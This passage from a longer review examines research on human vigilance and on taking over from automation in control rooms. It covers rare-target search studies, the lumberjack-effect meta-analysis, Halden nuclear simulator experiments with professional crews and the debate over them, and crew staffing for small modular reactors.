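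People don't always rely on automation. In experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron also reviews, students could hand over a sorting task to an automated system, but only 35% did so in normal conditions and 50% when they were busy. When Riley repeated the experiment with professional pilots, however, a third of them kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

### Targets that almost never appear

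People can miss a target because it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did.

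In signal detection theory, an ideal observer also misses more targets as they become rarer. The table compares this observer with people, assuming that d′ is 3 and that misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| Images containing a target | Targets people missed | Targets an ideal observer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 51% |

By this rough comparison, people adjusted to rarity less than the ideal observer would have. The same behaviour would be a mistake at an airport, where missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag. People also spent less time on empty images when targets were rare, which suggests they tended to give up the search early.

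Some of the misses may have been slips of the hand. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections with harder images, and many misses remained. Control-room operators can usually go back to a reading, so the misses that remain after correction are more relevant to control rooms. However, operators don't have to search a new scene every few seconds, as the people in these experiments did.

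### Students in a simulated nuclear control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had little evidence of this kind from its own industry, and much of its guidance on control-room design draws on research from aviation and defence. In 2012 it began the Human Performance Test Facility programme to collect data on nuclear tasks. Professional crews are expensive and hard to recruit, so the NRC and researchers at the University of Central Florida, including Lauren Reinerman-Jones, trained students to act as reactor operators.

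*Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments, in which students worked at simplified versions of real control panels. They checked the state of instruments, operated controls, and watched readings for changes, a task called detection. Detection was the most difficult task and produced the highest workload with every type of screen and in every operator role. This fits the view that watching is hard work. But workload and performance sometimes diverged, so a high workload score can't replace a count of missed changes.

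The researchers left out tasks that require deep knowledge of the plant because the students lacked it, so the results apply only to following rules and carrying out practised actions. A fourth experiment used formerly licensed operators and a full-scale simulator. A former operator on the research team played the crew's supervisor to keep sessions alike. According to the NRC, this experiment further validated the earlier findings. This supports using students to learn which tasks are harder than others. Showing that students and operators miss equally many changes would require comparing their actual detection rates, because both groups could find detection the hardest task and still differ greatly in how well they do it.

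Later experiments in the programme added automation. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that goes ahead unless the operator objects. The second kind sped up responses in some situations, but it didn't consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it, especially on simpler tasks. Detection remained the most demanding task under the lower level of automation. The participants were working through emergency procedures, though, so we can learn more from these experiments about noticing changes during a busy period than during six quiet hours.

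### Does the experiment create the problem?

Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that the experiments themselves produce the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. He called it "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, people can pay attention for hours to something they have chosen and care about, but experimenters make them watch a meaningless display that they can't leave and then treat the result as a limit of human attention.

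The radar observers are a counterexample, since their task was real and lives depended on it. However, the wartime reports weren't controlled measurements, and long flights are tiring for many reasons. Mackworth also tried to give the task a purpose by showing some participants an aircraft that was supposedly entering a danger zone and telling them to expect more signals there. Shalev reports that this made no difference, though a pretend danger is a weak test of whether a real purpose would help.

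Other species provide a stranger reply. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders' detections fell from 57% to 40% over three periods of about four minutes each, while people's fell from roughly 80% to 70%. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline in a follow-up study. A spider presumably doesn't resent a pointless assignment, so something simpler than resentment can produce a decrement. Still, the experimenters imposed the display on the spiders too. (Dolphins, which can sleep with half of the brain at a time, kept detecting sounds for at least 120 hours.)

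Hancock's objection is best read as a limit on what the clock test can establish. The test shows that people's performance declines at an imposed, monotonous task, but it doesn't show how well they would watch in general. This is only partly reassuring for plants, because operators didn't choose their displays either. But operators understand what the readings mean, and they can decide which ones to examine and look for the cause of anything odd. If Hancock is right, the performance of people with that freedom should decline less than that of people who watch the same readings in a fixed order, even when the faults are equally rare.

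## Laboratory experiments on taking over suddenly

In most vigilance experiments, the task ends when a person reports the signal, but an operator who hears an alarm still has to find the fault and correct it. She may fail because she has lost track of the process, no longer knows how to run it by hand, or runs out of time. Better displays might help her follow the process, practice might help her run it by hand, and a slower process or an automatic shutdown might help when time is short. Experimenters have often varied two or three of these factors at once, so their results seldom show which one caused a bad takeover.

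### Losing track of the process

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. They varied how much of the decision they left to the person. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had worked with more automation knew less about the situation and took longer to decide. Those who had kept an intermediate share of control did better than those who had kept none.

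Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who only watch decisions take in less than people who make them. Lost awareness is a more plausible cause here than lost skill, because skill has little time to fade in a laboratory experiment. But something else, such as the surprise of being back in charge, may have caused both the low awareness and the slow decisions. A slow decision also isn't always a bad one. Bainbridge expected people to decide better if they could look around first, and people who know they have lost track have good reason to do so.

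People who are more aware of what an automated system is doing don't always recover better when they have to take over. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, asked 30 students to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The researchers divided the task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations from manual control to full automation. In some trials, the computer handed control back to the students at three random times, for a minute each. In others, the screen froze and the students answered questions about what was happening.

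The students recovered worst when they had been able to queue boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that they were thinking about future boxes when the computer failed. At one of the levels of automation that allowed queueing, the computer also chose the strategy, and the students understood the state of the task better than they did under manual control. They understood it even under full automation, probably because they had more time to look. The students faced the failures and answered questions about the task in separate trials, so nobody measured their awareness at the moment of a failure. Still, the results suggest that a person can understand a task well in general but be thinking about the wrong part of it when they have to take over.

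An interruption can lower an operator's awareness of a system without affecting their skill. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (2018), van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen trained 22 students to supervise a simulated system that holds a ship in position with its own propellers. The students watched nine readings until an alarm told them to act. Each student did the task both with and without a prior interruption, so differences in skill between groups could not distort the comparison. An aid that pointed out which readings had changed helped students regain awareness after an interruption, but increased their workload when there had been none. An operator who has watched the screen all night may lose track in a different way from someone who was called away, but also has to work out what has changed.

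### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens human performance when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, attributes the worse performance to people not noticing the failure, not understanding it, or having lost the manual skill to deal with it. He expects people to respond worst to the first failure, because nothing has prepared them for it.

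One experiment he describes had people move a simulated robotic arm past hazards. Some steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked perfectly during practice and for six trials. On the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials, but they performed worst when the automation failed. The guidance line had also helped in routine trials, but its failure did little harm to performance. The people using it still had to move the arm themselves, so they had a reason to keep watching where it went.

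In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to find out how general this pattern is. To rank very different machines by their degree of automation, they divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only offers a diagnosis. They ranked conditions only within the same experiment, so they did not have to decide whether an autopilot is more automated than a diagnostic aid.

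They then ranked the results in each experiment and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time. These are the averages for the four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
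| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures support the lumberjack effect, but the benefit of automation is more consistent than the harm. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance with more automation, and Endsley and Kiris's had one of the strongest correlations, at −0.84. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the result for workload just missed significance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of the experiment with coloured boxes, reports that awareness tended to rise with automation, contrary to the general trend.

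A rank correlation also does not measure the size of an effect. If every increase in automation made recovery slower by a statistically significant amount, the correlation would be −1 whether that amount was one second or ten minutes. Onnasch's team treated differences that were not significant as ties, so a large effect in a small experiment could be counted as a tie.

The measure of awareness included mistakes such as following wrong advice from the machine, on the grounds that a person who does so has not realised that the machine is wrong. That is a reasonable way to describe such mistakes, but it means the analysis can't show that lost awareness caused them. Wickens calls the effect on awareness weak and warns that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

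The harm appeared to be greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In experiments where it did, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Stopping automation before that point has become a popular rule for designers. The general idea is plausible, since people remember better what they have worked out for themselves, but the figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin group, which is weak evidence for such a rule.

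Professionals took part in only three of the 18 experiments, and nearly all the rest used students. Onnasch's team found no sign that experience changed the result, but an effect would have been hard to detect with so few experiments on professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex work settings, doubt that simple laboratory tasks can predict what happens in those settings at all.

### Pump faults in a simulated chemical plant

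Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, came closer to a control room by simulating a plant that mixed an imaginary chemical for two customers. Sixteen employees of Idaho National Laboratory, four of whom had worked as process operators, had to keep seven temperatures, tank levels and concentrations within limits. After a day of training, they ran the plant in four ways over four sessions: doing everything by hand, approving or ignoring fixes that the computer proposed, choosing which sections to automate, and watching while the computer did everything.

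Sometimes a customer changed an order, which the automation could handle. At other times a pump gradually lost flow without an explicit warning, or its automatic control failed, and the operator had to step in. The table gives the average time that at least one reading was out of range in the minute after each kind of event:

| How the plant was run | After a changed order | After a pump fault |
|---|---|---|
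| By hand | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Computer proposed fixes | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Operator chose what to automate | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 second | 16.7 seconds |

This is a nearly pure example of the lumberjack effect, and the results show the size of the effect, which a rank correlation does not. Full automation cut the time out of range by 7 seconds after each changed order and added about 11 seconds after each fault. If every second out of range is equally harmful, automation is better overall when changed orders outnumber faults by at least 1.6 to 1. In a real plant, routine changes far outnumber faults, but a second out of range after a fault may do much more damage than one after a routine change.

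Lost skill can hardly explain the difference between 5.8 and 16.7 seconds, because the same people used all four methods and practised manual control in every session. Part of the difference came from the design, because operators using full automation had to switch the pump to manual before correcting its flow, a step that operators running the plant by hand didn't need. Switching takes a right-click and a menu choice, so it probably accounts for a few seconds at most. The rest more likely arose because people noticed the fault late or needed longer to understand it.

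The researchers' tests of awareness did not reveal this, however. When the simulation froze, people had to say which of the seven readings were out of range. They scored 6.83 out of 7 when working by hand and about 6.95 with automation. On recent events they scored 5.81 out of 6 by hand and 5.73 under full automation. With nearly all answers correct, the questions were too easy to separate the groups. They also didn't test whether people knew which pump was about to cause trouble, which a good operator would want to know. *Evaluation of operators' performance for automation design* (Lin, Yenn and Yang, 2009) likewise found similar awareness in automatic and semi-automatic modes of a simulated nuclear plant, although the automatic mode was less mentally demanding.

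Practice cut the average time out of range after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though everyone had already trained for a day. That improvement is about two-thirds as large as the gap between manual and fully automatic control. In an earlier version of the experiment, 101 undergraduates had only an hour of practice, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. Results from people's first day may therefore reflect inexperience more than automation. But participants in the later experiment met 32 pump faults in four sessions. An operator who meets one fault a year gets far less practice and is much more likely to be surprised.

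### Hand skills and reasoning skills

Operators who rarely run a plant themselves could lose the ability to control it, the ability to diagnose its faults, or both. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured the two abilities separately in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a student had to diagnose it, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

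On the second day, the students worked through five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked without help in the first. In the next three, one group got automatic diagnoses, another got diagnoses and a list of actions, and a third had an aid that also carried out the actions once the student agreed. A fourth group still had no help. In the last block, everyone worked without help again.

After the aids disappeared, the three groups of students who had used them identified about as many faults correctly as they had at the start, and did so faster. The two groups that had continued to carry out the actions themselves had become considerably better at manually keeping oxygen within limits, while the group whose aid had carried out the actions for them had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, but the experiment counts as a strong correlation of −0.82 in the later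 meta-analysis because that analysis uses only the order of the results.

The third group had gone only two hours without practising manual control, so its members had probably missed a chance to improve more than they had lost an existing skill. The aids supplied the diagnoses, but the researchers had told students to check them, and on average the students looked at 93.5% of the readings they needed to do so. This checking gave them practice in diagnosis, which helps to explain why that skill held up. An operator who stopped checking might lose it too, but this experiment was far too short to measure what happens over years.

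Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so lack of skill doesn't explain most of these failures. Nor does a simple failure to look, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Some students probably looked without taking in what they saw, or trusted the aid over the readings. The most automated aid did no worse here than the others, with 36% of its users accepting the wrong diagnosis compared with 43% and 50%.

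In an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, students recovered better with more automation. The most automated aid acted on its own unless the student stopped it, and students using it spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had a strong effect. Still, the result suggests that a takeover depends more on what people do while the automation is running than on how much the automation does.

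### One alarm in four hours

All of these experiments used frequent failures or short sessions. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, in *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, tried to recreate a long, uneventful shift. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 36 people with an average age of 22.6 and no nuclear experience each monitored a simulated reactor for four hours. They had little to do except answer a question every 20 minutes and record some readings every half-hour until the only alarm sounded, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. They then had to follow a paper procedure that the researchers expected to take about 20 minutes.

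Half of the participants could use the internet, their phones or books. The others had no such distractions. The table gives the number who cleared the alarm:

| Alarm sounded after | Time left | Cleared without distractions | Cleared with distractions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 150 minutes | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 92% |
| 2.5 hours | 90 minutes | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 58% |
| 3.5 hours | 30 minutes | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 33% |

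In total, 61% of participants cleared the alarm, including 14 of the 18 without distractions and 8 of the 18 with them. The experiment always ended after four hours, so the people who waited longest for the alarm also had the least time to respond, which may partly explain why they did much worse. Those who cleared the alarm took 51 minutes on average, and the group that waited longest had only 30. Many of its members might have succeeded with another half-hour.

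Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that the middle group, which had 90 minutes, also did worse. The deadline may have affected that group too. Nobody in the last group could have taken more than 30 minutes, so the successful people in the other two groups must have averaged at least 56 minutes, and some probably needed more than 90. A fairer comparison would count how many people in each group cleared the alarm within the first 30 minutes, because everyone had at least that long.

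Participants may also have forgotten some of their training. They trained for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers suspect that confusing procedures made their performance more variable. The last group had to remember the training for two hours longer than the first. The results would look the same whether people had forgotten how to use the interface or were worn out by the watch. A professional who has practised the procedure for years would be much less likely to forget it.

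The effect of distractions is easier to interpret, because people with and without them had the same time limits and training. But the effect was barely statistically significant, and the comparisons at each alarm time used groups of six people. The distractions may have reduced awareness before the alarm, or people may have kept using their phones after it.

The researchers used video recordings to test the first explanation. On average, people spent 49% of their time looking only at the main display, 7% dividing their attention between it and something else, and 44% looking elsewhere. Even people without phones or books often looked around the room. But the share of time people spent watching the display before the alarm did not reliably predict how well they handled it. The test seems to have included only the people who cleared the alarm, so it could easily have missed a real effect.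 Watching the display may also have done little to prepare them, because it had shown a healthy reactor for hours, and once the alarm sounded they needed to find and follow the right procedure.

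## Simulator studies with professional nuclear crews

The MIT participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training and worked alone. A licensed reactor operator has years of practice and two or three colleagues in the room, and either the experience or the colleagues could prevent the failures seen in students. Testing this requires professional crews, a realistic plant and repeatable faults. A full-scope simulator provides the plant by connecting a complete control room to a computer model of the reactor, turbine, pumps and pipes. When an operator closes a valve, readings and alarms change across the room much as they would in a real plant.

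### The laboratory at Halden

Much of this research comes from Halden, Norway, where the Halden Project began in 1958 as joint international research around a reactor. Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability for First-of-a-Kind Technologies*, call it the longest-running nuclear research project in the world. The reactor closed in 2018, but the research on people continued. Most of it takes place in the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory (HAMMLAB), which dates from 1983 and belongs to Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE). IFE (2022) lists three full-scope simulators there, which model a pressurised-water plant, a Swedish boiling-water plant and an imagined plant with twelve small reactors.

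Professional crews run a simulated plant while researchers in a gallery control the faults and score the response. Blackett and colleagues point out that researchers can vary a dangerous scenario and watch what people do, which they could not safely do in a working plant. By 2022 the project had completed nine full-scope studies of how operators work with automation.

The drawback is that these studies use few crews. Three of the experiments described below had eight each. Suppose full automation delays the right response by one minute on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes between crews. A comparison of two conditions across eight crews would then fail to reach statistical significance about three times in four. When a Halden experiment finds no effect, there may be none, or it may be too small to detect with eight crews.

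### Automation starts up a plant

In 2009, Halden researchers let automation run a whole simulated plant. It carried out the tasks that bring a reactor from cold start-up to 50% power and did basic monitoring, and the operators had to support it when systems failed. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk about four experiments they had reanalysed, the operators had never worked with automation that took active control of an entire plant. The researchers expected such automation to put operators out of the loop, so they searched the data for moments when it had.

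The researchers first searched all the performance data for outliers, such as unusually low awareness or poor task performance. A process expert also followed each run and pressed a button when the crew fell out of the loop and again when it came back. Specialists then reviewed the possible cases using video, simulator logs and interviews. This left 17 probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 cases counted as in the loop. The researchers examined the 17 again to find the true ones, and Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected loss of performance was absent.

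This is reasonable evidence that professional crews usually coped when highly automated systems failed, even though the automation was new to them. It is weaker evidence that automation did no harm, because the experiment varied the displays, the number of processes a crew controlled and the difficulty of the scenarios, but not how much the automation did. No crews started the same plant by hand for comparison. Repeated screening reduces the risk of counting an ordinary mistake as an out-of-the-loop event, but it would probably also exclude cases in which a crew understood the plant slightly late. A start-up also keeps a crew busy, whereas the operator on the invented night shift had six hours in which nothing seemed to change.

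Jamieson and Skraaning found a more basic problem when they reanalysed an experiment from 1998. A team of experts had classified each of its six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these classifications by measuring how often automatic controllers, protections and programs acted, how long they were active, and how often operators did the work by hand. Different formulas gave different rankings, and almost any classification of a scenario was possible. Laboratory researchers can usually rank the aids they have built, but in a plant with hundreds of automatic devices, the ranking may be arbitrary.

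### Automated procedures

Two experiments from 2002 avoided that problem by automating one well-defined job, that of following written procedures. The researchers compared versions of a computerised procedure system that took over different amounts of this job.

The first experiment used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on participants' handling of failures, awareness or workload. If each participant used all three versions, the reported statistics imply that there were only six participants. They worked individually, and using the computerised procedures was optional. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so it is unclear how far this counts as a study of professionals.

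The second experiment, at HAMMLAB, is the better of the two. Eight crews of three licensed operators each worked through four scenarios, once with manual procedures and once with each of three increasing degrees of automation. Every scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The operators had to notice the open valve and shut a separate block valve behind it. The relief system then came into use twice, first after a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and later when the reactor tripped. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

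Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published the results as a test of the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. More automation did not significantly change how well crews handled the failure or how hard they felt they were working. Awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

As automation increased, operators scored better on the awareness questionnaire but reported more of the difficulties typical of being out of the loop. The increase in reported difficulties was statistically clear. Both results appear to come from individual operators' answers, while the researchers judged performance by crew. If so, the measures that showed an effect were based on more data than the ones that showed none.

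### The dispute over the second experiment

Both sides in the debate that followed were defending their own earlier work. Wickens, who named the lumberjack effect, and Onnasch, who led the meta-analysis supporting it, replied with two colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They considered the experiment valuable but argued that it could not support the conclusion that the effect "has little to offer designers". Endsley, whose out-of-the-loop experiments appear in the previous section, added criticisms in 2024, and Jamieson and Skraaning answered them the same year.

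Wickens and colleagues' main objection is that the fault was in the plant, where a valve stuck while the automated procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, for example when a procedure system vanishes or recommends a wrong step. A system that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve for as long as it works.

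Endsley disagreed with her allies on this point because she considered the stuck valve representative of many real automation failures. She has a good case, since the automated procedure reached a condition it could not handle and left the crew to cope, much as happened when the invented reactor's cooling valve reached its limit. The experiment therefore bears on the control-room problem even if it does not test the lumberjack effect as Wickens defines it. But Jamieson and Skraaning have not been consistent about what they measured. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* includes a table of studies with non-student participants, which lists the experiment's null result under routine performance, not under performance after a return to manual control. Their 2020 paper treats the same result as performance in a failure.

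The awareness measure is a more serious weakness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers scored how closely those ratings matched experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, people may have worked out what they did not understand earlier.

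Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no awareness measure is properly validated for process control. They had used a questionnaire at the end because stopping the simulation to ask questions might disturb the operators' work. They added that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators were not trying to recall a single distant event. These are fair reasons for using the questionnaire, but they don't answer the objection. An operator can correctly rate the valve as very important after spending ten minutes discovering that it was open. The experiment may show that operators with more automation judged the situation better afterwards, but it doesn't show that they knew more about the plant when the valve stuck.

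Wickens and colleagues also object that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' self-reports, and ask why they collected them if the answers didn't matter. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may have disliked unfamiliar automation, or may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Both are possible. The lumberjack effect is a claim about performance, so a feeling of being out of the loop cannot confirm it when performance did not measurably suffer. But the self-reports come from the same people in the same scenarios as the awareness score, which is a good reason not to treat that score as settled.

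On statistical power, Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the original test "may have been on the weaker side". They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series. By their calculation, the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but it again found no significant one. The p-values were 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance, with no sign of a trend. This is the best answer in the exchange. The 94% figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the analysis could have missed a smaller one, but the enlarged data make a large average effect on this kind of task unlikely.

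Wickens and colleagues' last objection is that nobody measured routine performance in the second experiment, so it can't show the trade-off that the lumberjack effect predicts. This is correct, but it matters less for the claim that people struggle to take over. Testing that claim requires comparing takeovers after more and less automation, and the experiment includes that comparison.

Endsley's more important objection was that every scenario contained the same kind of fault, so after the first one the crews were unlikely to be surprised. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews never discovered the block valve, and crews that had used it once did not always use it promptly the next time. This shows that the scenarios remained difficult, but crews can struggle even with a fault they expect. To measure surprise, researchers would have to compare only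 the first scenario each crew faced. With eight crews and four degrees of automation, that leaves about two crews for each degree, far too few for any conclusion. The experiment can therefore hardly test Wickens's prediction that people respond worst to the first failure.

She also argued that automation does most harm when other tasks compete for attention, and that working through a checklist involves little such competition. Jamieson and Skraaning called this "grossly incorrect", because crews had to watch for new deviations while diagnosing several developing problems at once. They know the scenarios better than she does, and their description is convincing. They were also right to reject her argument from overlapping confidence intervals, because such overlap can mislead when the same people take part in every condition.

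Endsley argues more broadly that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments without it don't refute it. She points to other experiments with professionals or military personnel in which the results leaned towards the effect but weren't statistically significant. In one, 20 experienced air traffic controllers did better with an aid that spotted conflicts between aircraft, as long as it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it (p = 0.14). If the unreliable aid made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Jamieson and Skraaning's table records the result as zero, which omits the direction of the trend, but such a weak trend gives Endsley little support.

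The 2020 paper still gives designers a reason to doubt that a pattern from student experiments will hold in every control room. A crew of three with good procedures can let a computer carry out parts of them without becoming noticeably worse at dealing with a stuck valve. The experiment is much weaker evidence about automation that runs the plant itself, because an operator following an automated checklist still has a reason to pay attention to each step. It also does not support the stronger conclusion that automation improves professionals' awareness.

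### What counts as an automation failure

The quarrel was partly about what should count as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson had already tried to settle this by classifying the ways automation goes wrong. Skraaning (2024) set out the classification in a later talk, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*.

In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks because it loses power, its hardware malfunctions, or a program error produces missing or wrong output. If the controller on the invented reactor had lost power, the cooling valve would have stopped moving, and the operator could have seen the temperature drift away from 80°C.

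In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but interact badly with the rest of the plant. In one kind, the automation "camouflages" a fault, as when the invented reactor's controller hid a blocked strainer by opening the valve further. Another kind begins with a faulty sensor. If a tank's level gauge sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps adding liquid until the tank overflows. Both cases look reassuring on the main screen for a while, because it shows either the reading that the controller is holding steady or the false reading that it is working to correct. An operator has to check something else, such as the valve's position or how much liquid has gone into the tank.

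The classification also covers breakdowns between people and automation, for example when a system changes its mode without making this clear or blocks an action the operator needs to take. The last group covers human and organisational problems, such as wrong settings, poor training, fatigue and poor coordination within crews. Skraaning and Jamieson separate this group from the challenges that automation itself causes. Endsley objected that the groups overlap, since people often choose a wrong setting because the controls are badly designed. She is right, and the overlap would cause problems for anyone who used the classification to assign blame. But Skraaning and Jamieson meant it as a source of realistic faults for experiments, where some overlap does little harm.

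She also pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that this needed evidence and said they were collecting it. At HAMMSAT, a small satellite laboratory, operators work alone with a simulated small reactor and its built-in automation. Skraaning describes an example scenario in which the automation hides faults in the process and keeps working towards its own targets without detecting those faults, while automatic systems work against each other. The experiments are meant to find out whether such failures harm performance and safety, and then to test ways of helping the operator. IFE (2024) scheduled a talk on the second HAMMSAT experiment for a meeting in May 2025.

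If systemic failures prove harder to handle, the many laboratory experiments in which an aid disappears will have understated one part of the problem. That result would also limit the conclusions we can draw from the 2002 experiment, in which the automated procedure stopped at the fault instead of hiding it.

### Fewer people and more reactors

Operators at HAMMSAT work alone, while most real operators have a colleague who may notice what they miss. How much a colleague protects a plant matters for small reactors. According to Blackett and colleagues, the American company NuScale has proposed that three senior operators run up to twelve reactors from one room. Conventional plants typically have at least three operators for each reactor.

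Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, tested smaller crew sizes using eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Four crews worked in a conventional plant setting, and the other four worked at HAMMLAB, where the simulated plant had passive safety systems. These systems use forces such as gravity to cool the reactor without pumps or outside power. All eight crews faced serious accidents, including a turbine hall fire and a burst steam generator tube combined with a stuck valve.

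Crews of four performed better than crews of three in the conventional setting, but at HAMMLAB crews of two performed better than crews of four. Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, report that the original researchers attributed this to control rooms designed for different numbers of people. A compact room with shared computer displays may suit two people, while a traditional room needs more. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show which difference mattered because the two settings had different plants, control rooms and crews. However, the smaller crews reported a higher workload, especially the person who served as both supervisor and operator, and participants doubted that they could keep an overview of the plant under sustained stress.

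The 2009 start-up experiment also compared three-person crews controlling one nuclear process with three-person crews controlling two. Crews performed their tasks better with one process but had higher awareness with two. Blackett and colleagues suggest that crews with two processes put awareness ahead of other tasks, or made more use of the displays that showed what the automation was doing. Higher awareness did not go with better performance among these professionals, and the same was sometimes true of students.

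Arigi and Eitrheim describe Halden tests from 2022 and 2023 in which 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden worked in four crews of two and four crews of three. Each crew ran six simulated small reactors, and nobody told them how to divide the work. In the two-person crews, each operator usually took three reactors. The three-person crews also divided the reactors, but often one member watched all six while another acted and the third checked the action.

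In one scenario, a reactor's power began to rise abnormally. Every crew of three noticed the rise on the large wall display within seconds, while the crews of two missed it for at least a few minutes. The larger crews noticed it sooner because they could spare someone to watch the display, whereas the pairs relied more on alarms. When the person watching had to help check another operator's actions, they watched the display less well.

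Differences in training may explain some of the gap. The first two crews learned the plant in a classroom from pictures of the screens, while later crews practised on the simulator. The crews of two seem to have gone first, so up to half of them probably had the poorer training. With four crews of each size, two badly prepared crews could make a large difference. However, the crews of two that trained on the simulator also missed the rising power.

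Arigi and Eitrheim found no consistent difference in workload between crews of two and crews of three. The pairs kept their workload down by checking each other's actions less and spending less time on reactors that seemed fine. A manager who asked only whether the operators felt overloaded would conclude that two people were enough. When several reactors had trouble at once, crews of both sizes became uncomfortable and usually talked less, and some operators wrongly assumed that a colleague was dealing with a problem.

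IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), the draft programme for a meeting on 12–15 October 2026, lists talks on error modes and shared awareness in plants with several small reactors, on how operators in those plants check each other's work, and on what happens when an overview display fails. The talk on display failure could show how much crews depend on the wall display that helped the crews of three notice the rising power.

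The six-reactor scenarios lasted at most about 20 minutes, and the one without a fault lasted about ten. Arigi and Eitrheim say that long periods of passive monitoring are "less suitable topics for simulator studies". We can therefore learn a good deal from Halden's experiments about how professionals handle a fault when they are already alert, but very little about how they would handle one after six uneventful hours.

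## Field observation of working control rooms

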